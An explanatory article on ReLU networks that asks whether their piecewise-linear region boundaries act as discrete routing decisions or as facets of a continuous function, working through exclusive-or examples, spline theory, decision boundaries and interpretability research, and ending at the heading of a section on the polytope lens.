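# Whether the region boundaries of ReLU networks are discrete routing decisions

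## The question and the networks it is about

A ReLU network is an artificial neural network whose units apply the rectified linear unit function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For any given input, each unit is therefore either on, passing a positive number forward, or off, outputting zero. When the set of units that are on is fixed, the whole network computes an affine map, which is one matrix multiplication plus a constant. Inputs that turn on a different set of units generally get a different affine map.

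There are two ways to read this fact. On the first, the units are switches that the input sets, and their settings determine which computation the network applies to it. On the second, the network is a continuous function made of flat pieces, like a faceted dome that approximates a round one, and the on/off states only record which piece the input lies on.

Both readings are mathematically correct. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, list them as "distinct, yet ultimately equivalent" views. In one, the matrix that applies at an input gives how fast each output changes with each input coordinate. In another, the matrices form a set from which the network selects one for each input. The disagreement is about how to interpret the pieces of trained networks. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, asks whether the pieces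 follow a smooth curve with finer and finer resolution or reflect discrete decisions that send inputs to qualitatively different processing.

Balogh compares neural networks to electrical relays. Engineers analysed relay circuits with the continuous mathematics of current until Claude Shannon showed, in the late 1930s, that open and closed switches carry out Boolean logic and that the strength of the current does not matter. Balogh claims that the on/off pattern in a neural network settles whether an input needs a certain kind of processing, but that the size of the signals, unlike the strength of the current in a relay circuit, still carries information that the pattern lacks. So the discrete and continuous readings need not conflict. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) gives every input both a discrete label and a continuous representation, and separates the information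 each gives about the correct answer.

The choice matters for explaining what a network does. If the switch reading holds in a useful sense, an explanation can be a program with a list of conditions and a branch for each. A reader could check which condition an input met, follow its branch, and predict what would happen if the condition had failed. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, convert a network into a decision tree that computes exactly the same outputs. However, each node of the tree tests a weighted combination of many inputs at once, and they grant that the trees become hard to interpret as they grow. They therefore summarise a tree by how much each input feature contributes to the result. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, makes a looser attempt, describing one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small as an if/else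 program with 27 named neurons. The program groups the other neurons, about 3,040 of them, into a single entry, and Balogh warns that it depicts the layer's functional organisation and is not a literal causal program.

On the second reading, there is no such list to find. An explanation would describe slopes: which input directions move the output, how strongly, and how this changes from place to place. Two neighbouring pieces with almost the same slope would then be two samples of one curve, and treating them as separate cases would invent a distinction. Both readings agree that the network is one linear transformation inside a single piece, and *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) calls it highly interpretable there for that reason. They disagree about the significance of crossing from one piece to the next.

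### Neurons, layers and scores

Each unit, called a neuron, receives a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, sums the products and adds another number, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, z = w·x + b, and its output is max(0, z). Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs fit the training data.

Geometrically, a neuron with two inputs divides the plane of possible inputs along a straight line into a side where it is on and a side where it is off. With more inputs, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface of higher dimension. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes the weights as determining the tilt of this surface and the bias as determining its height. One can also write the neuron's output as the product g·z, where the gate g is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise.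 This makes the switch visible in the notation without changing the arithmetic.

A layer is a group of neurons that all receive the same inputs, and their outputs together form the input to the next layer. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) defines a network with d hidden layers as d + 1 affine maps alternating with d applications of ReLU, so the final layer has no ReLU. The resulting function is continuous because when a neuron's pre-activation z reaches zero, the "on" formula (z) and the "off" formula (0) both give 0.

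Conversely, for every continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces, there is a ReLU network that computes it, a result Stargalla and colleagues credit to Arora and co-authors. The flat-piece form therefore does not by itself support either reading. A close approximation to a sine wave can have this form, and so can a function that is constant except for a steep, narrow ramp between two levels, which is about as close to an if/else statement as a continuous function can get.

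Many of the networks in this debate are classifiers. The last layer of a classifier produces a numerical score for each class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. If there are only two classes, the last layer can instead produce a single number whose sign determines the answer.

A network of two neurons can illustrate both readings. In the exclusive-or problem, which Sattelberg and colleagues also use as an illustration, the inputs x and y are each either −1 or 1, and the output should be positive when they differ and negative when they are equal. The first neuron has pre-activation x + y + 2, the second has x + y, and the output is ReLU(x + y + 2) − 2·ReLU(x + y) − 1. Together, the neurons have three possible states.

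| Value of x + y | Neurons that are on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| −2 or less | neither | −1 |
| above −2, up to 0 | the first | x + y + 1 |
| above 0 | both | 1 − x − y |

The inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) sum to 0 and produce 1, while (1, 1) and (−1, −1) produce −1, as the problem requires. The table is a small program with three branches. Plotted against x + y, the same function is flat at −1, then rises to a peak of 1, then falls, with no gaps. The plot and the table contain the same information.

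### Transformers

The sharpest recent version of the view that region boundaries act as switches concerns language models, which are not plain ReLU networks. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer. Its smallest version, GPT-2 Small, has 12 blocks and 124 million parameters (mostly weights and biases).

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model predicts the next token by scoring every token in its vocabulary and converting the scores into probabilities, so it is in effect a classifier with tens of thousands of classes.

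At each position in the text the model maintains a running vector, the residual stream, which in GPT-2 Small is 768 numbers long. Every block reads this vector and adds something to it, in two steps. The first step, attention, brings in information from earlier positions: it computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of what those positions hold. The second step is the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), which handles each position on its own. This is the part that resembles a ReLU network, and its formula is

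MLP(x) = W_out · GELU(W_in x + b_in) + b_out.

The matrix W_in expands the 768 numbers into pre-activations for 3,072 neurons, the function GELU acts on each separately, and W_out maps the result back to 768 numbers, which the model adds to the residual stream. Each token goes through all 3,072 neurons, and Balogh is explicit that the hardware skips nothing. A "path" through an MLP layer can therefore only mean a pattern of neuron contributions, not a separate component.

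GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Far from zero the two functions are nearly the same. GELU turns 3 into about 2.996 and −3 into about −0.004. Near zero they differ more. GELU turns 0.5 into about 0.35 and −0.5 into about −0.15, and its graph bends gradually where ReLU has a corner. Balogh calls GELU neurons "piecewise-linear", but they are only approximately so. A GELU neuron has no exact point at which it switches, so sorting such neurons into on and off requires a threshold. Balogh counts a neuron as on when its output is above 0.1.

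Work on these models often uses perplexity and ablation. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 32 means that the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to an even choice among 32 tokens. Ablation means removing a component, often by setting its output to zero, and measuring the effect on the model's performance. Balogh measured a perplexity of 32.3 for GPT-2 Small on roughly half a million tokens of Wikipedia text, and 37.7 after zeroing the output of the last MLP layer. This rise is evidence that the layer contributes to prediction, but removing the whole layer does not show how it contributes.

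### How the question arose

Since 2014, researchers have counted the flat pieces of ReLU networks as a measure of how complicated a function a network can represent. In 2018, *A Spline Theory of Deep Learning*, by Balestriero and Baraniuk, connected the subject to approximation theory. It showed that a large class of deep networks are compositions of splines, functions pieced together from simple segments, and that for a given input the output is an affine transformation of that input. In September 2022, Black and colleagues brought the pieces into interpretability research with the "polytope lens", which proposed them as basic units for describing what a network has learned. In March 2026, Balogh accepted the spline account and proposed that, along the data a model encounters, the borders between pieces also implement binary decisions about which tokens need nonlinear processing.

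The geometry was never contested. A commenter on the forum version of *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* pointed out that any ReLU network manipulates polytopes, even one with random weights. If untrained networks also have switches and borders, finding them in a trained network cannot show that training has produced decisions.

### Several things called a boundary

This debate is hard to follow largely because "boundary" is used in two senses. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), a neuron's boundary is the set of inputs at which its pre-activation is zero, and the network's boundary is the union of these sets. These are region boundaries, where some neuron switches on or off. In *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), the decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs at which their scores are equal, which is where a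 classifier's answer can change.

In the exclusive-or network above, the neurons switch at x + y = −2 and x + y = 0, but the answer changes at x + y = −1 and x + y = 1. The second neuron switches exactly where the output peaks, which is where the positive answer is most secure.

The literature uses these terms less carefully. Sattelberg and colleagues use "decision boundary" both for the line where a single neuron's pre-activation changes sign and for the line where the network's classification changes, and one figure caption uses it in both senses. Black and colleagues add a third kind of boundary, a semantic one between inputs that mean different things to a person, and predict that region boundaries will reflect it. The "decisions" in Balogh's proposal concern whether a token needs nonlinear processing, not what the model answers, so two tokens could fall on opposite sides of such a decision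 and still lead the model to predict the same next word.

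## How a ReLU network divides its inputs into regions

The exclusive-or network in the previous section has one hidden layer, so its region boundaries are straight lines. A second hidden layer changes the geometry, and three hidden neurons are enough to show how. The following network computes exclusive-or on inputs of 0 and 1, the four corners of the unit square:

h1 = ReLU(x1), h2 = ReLU(x2), g = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), f = h1 + h2 − 2g.

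The neurons h1 and h2 make up the first hidden layer, g is the second, and f is the output. At (0, 0), all three hidden neurons output 0, and f is 0. At (1, 0), h1 outputs 1 and the other two output 0, so f = 1. By symmetry, f is also 1 at (0, 1). At (1, 1), all three hidden neurons output 1, so f = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

### Patterns and regions

The activation pattern of an input lists the gate of every hidden neuron, 1 for on and 0 for off. At (2, −1), for example, h1 outputs 2, h2 outputs 0 and g outputs 1, so in the order h1, h2, g the pattern is 101. A region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern.

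Three neurons could produce eight on/off patterns, but this network has only seven regions. The pattern 001 cannot occur because when h1 and h2 are off, the pre-activation of g is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, so g is off too.

ReLU networks normally produce only some of the possible on/off patterns of their neurons. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) work through a network with two inputs, two neurons in the first hidden layer and four in the second. Its six neurons allow 64 patterns, but only 22 occur. In the part of the input space where only the first neuron of the first layer is on, the four neurons of the second layer all receive the same single number and switch on as it passes 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. Their on/off states are therefore not independent there, since the third neuron, for example, cannot be on while the first is off.

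An input can also lie exactly on a boundary, where some neuron's pre-activation is zero, and conventions differ on how to treat it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf count the neuron as off in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018). Sudjianto and colleagues count it as on. Hanin and Rolnick leave such inputs out of every region in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019). The convention changes the pattern but not the output, since ReLU(0) = 0. In the example network, three corners of the unit square lie on boundaries. If zero counts as off, the four corners have four different patterns: 000, 100, 010 and 111. If zero counts as on, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all have the pattern 111, although their correct outputs are 1, 1 and 0. The tables and formulas below count zero as off.

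Hanin and Rolnick also warn that the literature often conflates two kinds of region. An activation region is a set of inputs with one pattern, which is the sense used here. A linear region is a largest connected area over which the output keeps the same gradient. Several activation regions can make up one linear region. For instance, if a whole layer is off on both sides of an earlier neuron's boundary, the output is the same constant on both sides. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* explicitly assumes that the two kinds coincide and acknowledges that this case violates the assumption. Hanin and Rolnick prove that for typical weights most activation regions lie in different linear regions. The exceptions still matter in principle, because they are region boundaries at which the function does not change.

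### The affine map of a region

The gates of a layer fit into a diagonal matrix D, with 1 on the diagonal for each neuron that is on, 0 for each that is off, and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a layer's pre-activations by D keeps the positive ones and sets the rest to zero, which is what ReLU does. In a network with two hidden layers, with weight matrices W1, W2, W3 and bias vectors b1, b2, b3, the computation then runs in three steps:

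y1 = D1(W1 x + b1)

y2 = D2(W2 y1 + b2)

f(x) = W3 y2 + b3

Substituting each line into the next gives

f(x) = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1 x + (W3 D2 W2 D1 b1 + W3 D2 b2 + b3).

The product in front of x is the region's matrix A, and the bracket is its constant c. For L hidden layers the same substitution gives

A = W_{L+1} D_L W_L ⋯ D_1 W_1

c = b_{L+1} + Σ_l W_{L+1} D_L W_L ⋯ W_{l+1} D_l b_l, with l running from 1 to L.

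The weights and biases are the same for every input. The D matrices depend on x but stay constant within a region, so the network is exactly affine there. Each bias contributes to c only through the neurons that are on between it and the output. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to list the regions of trained networks exactly. It starts from one input and finds the neighbouring regions with linear programming, a method for checking sets of linear inequalities.

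One can also read the formula as a sum over paths. A path runs from one input coordinate through one neuron in each layer to an output. It contributes the product of its weights to A if every neuron on it is on, and zero otherwise. Every ReLU network therefore routes its input in the sense that the gates determine which paths contribute to A.

In the example network, f also receives h1 and h2 directly, through what engineers call skip connections. These are linear maps, as Hein and colleagues point out, so they only add more terms to the sum. With gates d1, d2 and d3 for h1, h2 and g, the output is

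f = (1 − 2·d3)(d1·x1 + d2·x2) + 2·d3.

When h1 and g are both on, two paths lead from x1 to f. The direct path has weight 1 and the path through g has weight −2, so x1 has a coefficient of −1 in f. Setting the gates to each of the seven possible patterns gives the full list of regions.

| Pattern (h1, h2, g) | Inputs in the region | Affine map f | Gradient of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
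| 100 | 0 < x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 0 | x1 | (1, 0) |
| 101 | x1 > 1, x2 ≤ 0 | 2 − x1 | (−1, 0) |
| 010 | x1 ≤ 0, 0 < x2 ≤ 1 | x2 | (0, 1) |
| 011 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 > 1 | 2 − x2 | (0, −1) |
| 110 | x1 > 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x1 + x2 | (1, 1) |
| 111 | x1 > 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 > 1 | 2 − x1 − x2 | (−1, −1) |

All seven maps differ, so here the activation regions and linear regions are the same. The interior of the unit square overlaps only two of these regions, 110 and 111. Sattelberg and colleagues note that in practice, too, a network defines regions over all possible inputs, and some of them lie outside the range of the data or are too small to contain any of it.

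The derivation does not require an off neuron to output zero. Wei and colleagues carry it out for activations with any two slopes, including leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative pre-activations by a small number such as 0.01. With that slope, the diagonal entries are 1 and 0.01 instead of 1 and 0. The network still has the same kind of patterns, regions and boundaries, but no neuron blocks a signal completely. The division into regions follows from the corner in the activation function, whether or not one side of the corner is flat.

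### Why every region is convex

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Regions have this property because, for a fixed pattern, each gate restricts the input by a linear inequality. For a first-layer neuron, the inequality is w·x + b > 0 if the neuron is on and w·x + b ≤ 0 if it is off. With the first layer's gates fixed, the pre-activation of a second-layer neuron is also an affine function of x, by the formula above truncated at that layer, so its gate adds another linear inequality. The same argument applies to every later layer.

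An inequality of this kind describes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a hyperplane. Hein and colleagues write each region as the intersection of half-spaces, one for every hidden neuron. Half-spaces are convex, and an intersection of convex sets is convex, so each region is convex. For the pattern 110, the three inequalities are x1 > 0, x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 − 1 ≤ 0, which define a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

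Convexity means that a pattern cannot occur in two separate patches of the input space. If two photographs produce the same pattern in an image classifier, so does every pixel-by-pixel blend of the two. Fixing only part of the pattern does not guarantee convexity. For example, the set of inputs that turn g on, whatever the other gates are, contains (2, −2) and (−2, 2) but not their midpoint (0, 0). Linear regions can also fail to be convex, because one linear region can contain several activation regions. ReLU(1 − h1 − h2) is zero wherever h1 + h2 exceeds 1, a roughly L-shaped area that consists of three activation regions but forms one linear region.

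Hein and colleagues show that a ray from the origin eventually stays in a single region, because a network has finitely many regions and each is convex, so the ray crosses it in at most one stretch. From then on, each of a classifier's scores changes at a constant rate along the ray. Under a mild condition on the regions' matrices, they prove that for almost every direction, the gap between one class's score and all the others grows without limit, and the network's confidence in that class approaches 100%. In the example network, the ray through (1, 1) enters region 111 at (0.5, 0.5) and never leaves, and f equals 2 − 2t at each later point (t, t). The region can exist and the output can become extreme even if no training example lies that far out.

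### Why later boundaries bend

The boundaries of h1 and h2 are the lines x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, which divide the plane into four quadrants. The boundary of g is the set where h1 + h2 = 1, and its shape depends on the quadrant:

- Where x1 and x2 are both positive, h1 + h2 is x1 + x2, and the boundary is the diagonal segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1).
- Where x1 is positive and x2 is negative, h2 is zero, and the boundary is the vertical line x1 = 1.
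- Where x1 is negative and x2 is positive, the boundary is the horizontal line x2 = 1.
- Where both are negative, the pre-activation of g is −1 throughout, and there is no boundary.

The boundary runs up along x1 = 1 to (1, 0), diagonally to (0, 1), and then left along x2 = 1, turning 45 degrees at each of those two points. It cuts three of the four quadrants in two and misses the lower-left one, so there are seven regions.

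The same reason applies in general. Inside one region of the earlier layers, the pre-activation of a later neuron is an affine function of x, so it is zero on a piece of a hyperplane. (*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) adds the condition that the pre-activation must not be constant there, as that of g is in the lower left quadrant.) In the neighbouring region an earlier neuron has switched, so the coefficients are different and the piece has a different tilt. Robinson, Rasheed and San (2019), in *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks*, observe that the pieces still join up, because the boundary is continuous across the earlier ones. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for all but a negligible set of weights, a boundary can bend only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. Sattelberg and colleagues plotted this for a small network trained to separate a disc from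 a ring around it. The first layer's boundaries were straight lines, and the second layer's boundaries bent only where they crossed those lines.

Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, define a bent hyperplane as the set of all network inputs that the earlier layers map onto the flat boundary in a neuron's own input space. This definition makes the bends easier to picture. For g, the flat boundary is the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in the coordinates h1 and h2, which are never negative. The first layer maps the whole lower right quadrant onto the positive h1 axis by setting h2 to zero. It therefore maps every input with x1 = 1 and x2 ≤ 0 to the segment's end point (1, 0), and together these inputs form the vertical part of the boundary in the plane.

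In the same construction, if the bias of g were 0 instead of −1, its pre-activation would be h1 + h2, which is zero throughout the lower left quadrant, so the "boundary" would fill that whole quadrant. Grigsby and Lindsey give essentially this example and prove that almost all choices of weights and biases avoid such degenerate cases.

### Layers as splines

The formula f(x) = Ax + c, with A and c constant in each region, is also the definition of an affine spline. Approximation theorists who fitted functions with splines had long faced a difficulty: they had to choose both the pieces and the places where one piece gives way to the next. A max-affine spline avoids this. It takes R affine functions and outputs the largest of their values at x:

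s(x) = max over r of (a_r·x + β_r).

A max-affine spline outputs the largest of R affine functions at each input x, so the slopes and constants of those functions are enough to determine the regions. A ReLU neuron is the case R = 2, with affine functions 0 and w·x + b. Stacking max-affine splines, one for each output coordinate, gives a max-affine spline operator.

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) prove in *Mad Max*, the expanded version of *A Spline Theory of Deep Learning*, that a layer is a max-affine spline operator if it applies an affine map followed by ReLU or another convex, piecewise affine operation, such as max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image. A network composed of such layers is an affine spline. The theorem covers convolutional networks and networks with skip connections, but smooth activations must be approximated for it to apply.

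The composition is usually not a max-affine spline itself. A maximum of affine functions is always convex (its graph never curves downward), and a negative weight in a later layer can make the composition non-convex. In the example, g is still a max-affine spline of the original inputs, the largest of 0, x1 − 1, x2 − 1 and x1 + x2 − 1. The output f is not, because it subtracts 2g, so along the line x2 = 0 it rises from 0 to 1 and then falls. A single rule of taking the largest affine function therefore describes the choice within each layer but not, in general, the choice among the whole network's regions.

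Balestriero and Baraniuk also connect the choice of piece to vector quantisation, a data compression technique that divides a space into cells and replaces each vector with the number of its cell. In a spline layer, the record of which affine function is largest at each neuron is a code for the cell that contains the input. For a ReLU layer, this code is the layer's part of the activation pattern. This connection is the spline theory's strongest support for a discrete reading of the network.

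The best-known quantiser, K-means, assigns each vector to the nearest of K reference points. Completing the square shows how closely a spline layer resembles it. The index r that maximises a_r·x + β_r is also the one that minimises

‖a_r − x‖² − ‖a_r‖² − 2β_r.

If every β_r equals −½‖a_r‖², the last two terms cancel, and the neuron selects the a_r closest to x. For a ReLU neuron, the reference points are 0 and the weight vector w, and the condition is b = −½‖w‖². The neuron g happens to satisfy this condition, with weights (1, 1) and bias −1, so it is on exactly when (h1, h2) is closer to (1, 1) than to (0, 0). The neurons h1 and h2 do not satisfy it, because their biases would have to be −½. Training does not generally enforce the condition, so the cells of a trained layer are usually not groups of inputs around a central example.

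A ReLU network also differs from a standard quantiser because it applies an affine map to the input after choosing a cell, whereas the quantiser keeps only the cell number. Inputs in the same region can therefore receive different answers. Balestriero and Baraniuk saw this in a toy network with two inputs, hidden layers of 45 and 3 neurons and four classes, which reached 98% accuracy on its training set. Some regions contained training points from more than one class, which the region's affine map could still separate. Balestriero and Baraniuk also point out that the cells of a single later layer, traced back to the network's input, need not be convex or even connected. A single layer's code therefore labels inputs less neatly than the pattern of the whole network, although its cells are convex in the space of that layer's own inputs.

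The theorem establishes only the form of the function. It assumes nothing about training, data, or the task, so it implies nothing about why a network uses its regions.

In the same work, Balestriero and Baraniuk measured the distance between two images by the share of a layer's outputs whose selected pieces differ, and used it to find the nearest neighbours of test images from three standard image collections. They compared a network trained with correct labels, one trained with randomly shuffled labels and one with random, untrained weights. In the first few layers the neighbours looked alike in all three cases, and they concluded that early layers group images by visual features more than by class. They judged this from displayed examples, not a statistical test, but it suggests that an early layer's cells can group similar images together without any learning. Finding such groups is therefore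 weak evidence that the layer has learned to sort its inputs. The spline account is still used as a mathematical framework, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) includes a review of it.

### What changes when one neuron switches

If an input lies on only one neuron's boundary, a small enough step in any direction can change only that neuron's gate, because every other pre-activation is nonzero there and varies continuously. The maps on the two sides of the boundary therefore differ only by that neuron's contribution.

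Let the neuron's pre-activation near this point be z(x) = v·x + s, where the vector v is its gradient with respect to the network's input. Let u be the vector of changes in the network's outputs for each unit of the neuron's own output. With all later gates fixed, u is constant. If the neuron is off, the network computes some affine map A_off x + c_off. If it is on, the network computes the same map plus u·z(x), so

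A_on = A_off + u vᵀ and c_on = c_off + s u.

The matrix u vᵀ, a column times a row, has rank one (unless u or v is zero, in which case nothing changes), so its effect depends only on movement along one input direction, v, and shifts the output only along one direction, u. A step parallel to the boundary is at right angles to v, so it changes the output by the same amount under both maps. *On the Principles of ReLU Networks with One Hidden Layer* (2024) covers the case of a single hidden layer and a single output, where neighbouring pieces differ by exactly the switching neuron's weighted output.

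On the boundary z(x) is zero, so the two maps give the same output. Away from it they differ by u·z(x), which is proportional to the distance from the boundary. The output is therefore continuous across the boundary, even though the matrix changes abruptly there.

In the example, suppose an input moves from region 110 into region 111 across the diagonal segment. The pre-activation of g is x1 + x2 − 1, so v = (1, 1) and s = −1, and the output weight of g is u = −2. The gradient of f reverses from (1, 1) to (1, 1) − 2·(1, 1) = (−1, −1), and the constant changes from 0 to 2, but both maps give 1 everywhere on the segment. At (0.51, 0.51), just past it, the old map would give 1.02 and the new one gives 0.98. The two maps give nearly the same output close to the boundary and differ more as the input moves further into region 111.

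The rank-one formula also explains the bends. The pre-activation of g is an output of the first layer, so its gradient changes by a rank-one term when h2 switches on. When x1 is positive, the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1), so the boundary of g, which is perpendicular to it, turns from vertical to diagonal.

The effect of a switch depends on the state of the other neurons, because both u and v depend on their gates. Suppose x1 becomes positive and h1 turns on. If g is off, the gradient of f changes by (1, 0), and f rises with x1. If g is on, the path from h1 through g has weight −2 and outweighs the direct path, so u is −1, the gradient changes by (−1, 0), and f falls as x1 increases.

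## Region boundaries, decision boundaries and boundaries of meaning

A neuron can switch without changing a classifier's output. The exclusive-or network f = h1 + h2 − 2g can be used as a classifier that outputs 1 when f exceeds 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Where x1 and x2 are both positive, f equals x1 + x2 up to the line x1 + x2 = 1 and 2 − x1 − x2 beyond it. The output therefore changes from 0 to 1 at x1 + x2 = 1/2 and back to 0 at x1 + x2 = 3/2. The neuron g switches midway between these lines, at x1 + x2 = 1, where f is at its maximum and the output stays 1.

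Four inputs on the diagonal show how far the pattern and the answer can come apart.

| Input | Pattern (h1, h2, g) | f | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 110 | 0.2 | 0 |
| (0.45, 0.45) | 110 | 0.9 | 1 |
| (0.55, 0.55) | 111 | 0.9 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 111 | 0.2 | 0 |

The network gives different answers for the first two inputs, although they share a region, and exactly the same output for the middle two, which lie in different regions. The neuron g is still needed, because without it f would be 2 at (1, 1) and the network would give the wrong answer there.

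Unlike region and decision boundaries, a boundary of meaning, such as the one between handwritten 2s and 3s, has no equation in terms of the network's weights. Researchers use human labels in its place, but only some inputs have labels. In the exclusive-or problem, only four points are labelled, so many different decision boundaries fit them equally well.

### The form of the decision boundary

Inside one region, a classifier with several classes computes a score a_i·x + c_i for each class i, where a_i is a row of the region's matrix A and c_i is an entry of its constant c. The scores of classes i and j tie where

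(a_i − a_j)·x + (c_i − c_j) = 0.

This equation defines a hyperplane unless the two rows are equal. Within the region, the decision boundary between the two classes is the part of the hyperplane where no third class scores higher. If the hyperplane does not intersect the region, one of the two classes outscores the other throughout the region.

Setting each of the exclusive-or network's seven affine maps equal to 1/2 gives its whole decision boundary, which has two separate strands. The inner strand runs up the line x1 = 1/2 to (1/2, 0), diagonally to (0, 1/2), and then left along x2 = 1/2. The outer strand has the same shape, with 3/2 in place of 1/2. Together they cross all seven regions except the lower left quadrant, where f is 0 throughout. Each strand bends twice, where it crosses the boundaries of h1 and h2, and neither meets the boundary of g.

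The rank-one formula gives the size of a bend in the decision boundary. When a neuron switches on, the vector a_i − a_j changes by (u_i − u_j)v, where u_i and u_j are the neuron's effects on the two scores and v is the gradient of its pre-activation. If the two effects are equal, the decision boundary can cross the neuron's region boundary without bending.

A region boundary and a decision boundary can coincide, but only if the weights have exactly the right values. The bias of the output layer affects the scores but no hidden neuron's pre-activation, so changing it moves the decision boundary and leaves every region boundary in place. In the example, raising the threshold from 1/2 to 0.9 moves the strands in the upper right quadrant to x1 + x2 = 0.9 and x1 + x2 = 1.1, just either side of the boundary of g.

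### Exact decision boundaries of trained networks

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) derives this form for classifiers with a single output neuron and uses it to compute decision boundaries exactly. In the space of the last hidden layer's outputs, the decision boundary is a single hyperplane. Tracing it back through each region's affine map gives at most one flat piece per region, and these pieces make up the decision boundary in the input space. The bent boundary of a hidden neuron arises in the same way. The decision boundary lies where the output neuron's region boundary would be if that neuron applied a ReLU, which may be one reason the literature confuses the two terms.

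SplineCam starts from a polygon in a two-dimensional slice of the input space and cuts it along the lines where first-layer neurons switch. It computes the affine map in each cell, uses that map to find where second-layer neurons switch within the cell, and repeats this for each later layer. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it found about 1,000 regions in roughly seven minutes. The result is exact on the slice but does not cover the rest of the input space, and *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) leaves higher-dimensional slices to future research.

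Some region boundaries gather near the decision boundary. Humayun and colleagues trained networks to output the signed distance from a point to the surface of a shape, so the points with output zero trace the surface and serve as a decision boundary. Many neurons in the deeper layers switched close to this surface. The same architecture divided the plane more finely when trained on a more convoluted outline, and Humayun and colleagues suggest that the additional regions let the network follow the curves. This explanation favours the continuous reading, because a boundary made of flat pieces must bend to approximate a curve, and it can bend only where neurons switch. The evidence is pictures of a few networks with two or three inputs.

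SplineCam produces inputs that lie exactly on a decision boundary, so a person can look at them and judge whether their meaning is ambiguous too. In a classifier of clothing images, inputs on the boundary between tops and trousers had recognisable attributes of both. In a classifier of handwritten digits, however, some inputs on the boundary between 2 and 3 clearly looked like 3s.

In *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023) count the flat pieces of a decision boundary and compare that count with the number of regions. Every ReLU network is a difference F − G of two convex functions, each the largest of several affine functions, and the decision boundary is the set where F = G. Piwek et al. find this set by pooling the affine functions of both and locating where the largest function in the pool changes from one of F's to one of G's.

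In the exclusive-or network with its threshold of 1/2, F can be h1 + h2 and G can be 2g + 1/2. Let s be x1 + x2 in the upper right quadrant. As s grows, the largest function in the pool is first the constant 1/2, then s, then 2s − 3/2. The first and last belong to G and the middle one to F, so the answer changes at s = 1/2 and s = 3/2. When g switches at s = 1, F is 1 and G is 1/2, so the switch does not change which function is largest.

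Piwek and colleagues trained networks with two inputs and two hidden layers on two artificial tasks. Each hidden layer had 10 neurons for the task with points in nine clusters and 30 for the task with a spiral pattern. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Task and stage | Pieces of the decision boundary | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters, before training | 29 | 290 |
| Clusters, after training | 43 | 190 |
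| Spiral, before training | 90 | 2,432 |
| Spiral, after training | 377 | 1,915 |

Since a region contains at most one piece, the decision boundary of the trained networks passed through about a fifth of their regions. Before training, it passed through a tenth of them in the cluster task and about one in 27 in the spiral task. Training therefore increased the share of regions that the boundary crossed, but in about four-fifths of them the answer was still the same throughout. The number of regions and the number of boundary pieces both usually rose and then fell during training, but the number of regions peaked much earlier. A count of regions is thus a poor guide to where the answer changes. The method is too slow for large networks, where these proportions may not hold.

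In some networks the decision boundary passes through most of the regions. Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2023), in *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers*, study classifiers with d inputs, one hidden layer of d neurons and a single output. They prove that, apart from exceptional weights, the decision boundary has exactly 2^d − 2^m flat pieces. Here m is the number of hidden neurons whose output weights have the same sign as the output's constant term. The output is this constant plus a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, which are never negative, so it can be zero only where some neuron with a weight of the opposite sign is on. The decision boundary therefore misses the 2^m regions where no such neuron is on, but it has one flat piece in each of the others.

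If such a network has a decision boundary, m is at most d − 1, so the boundary crosses at least half of the 2^d regions. The network gives both answers within each region the boundary crosses, so the activation pattern alone does not determine the answer there.

Wei and colleagues use AffineLens to list regions exactly, but they only approximate decision boundaries. In their pictures of a six-layer network during training on the two-moons dataset, whose classes form two interlocking crescents, the decision boundary is a white band estimated from the network's outputs. They also describe the decision boundary as "formed by intersections of multiple hyperplanes" that neurons induce. Taken literally, this would place the decision boundary on the region boundaries, but normally only its bends lie there.

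### The polytope lens

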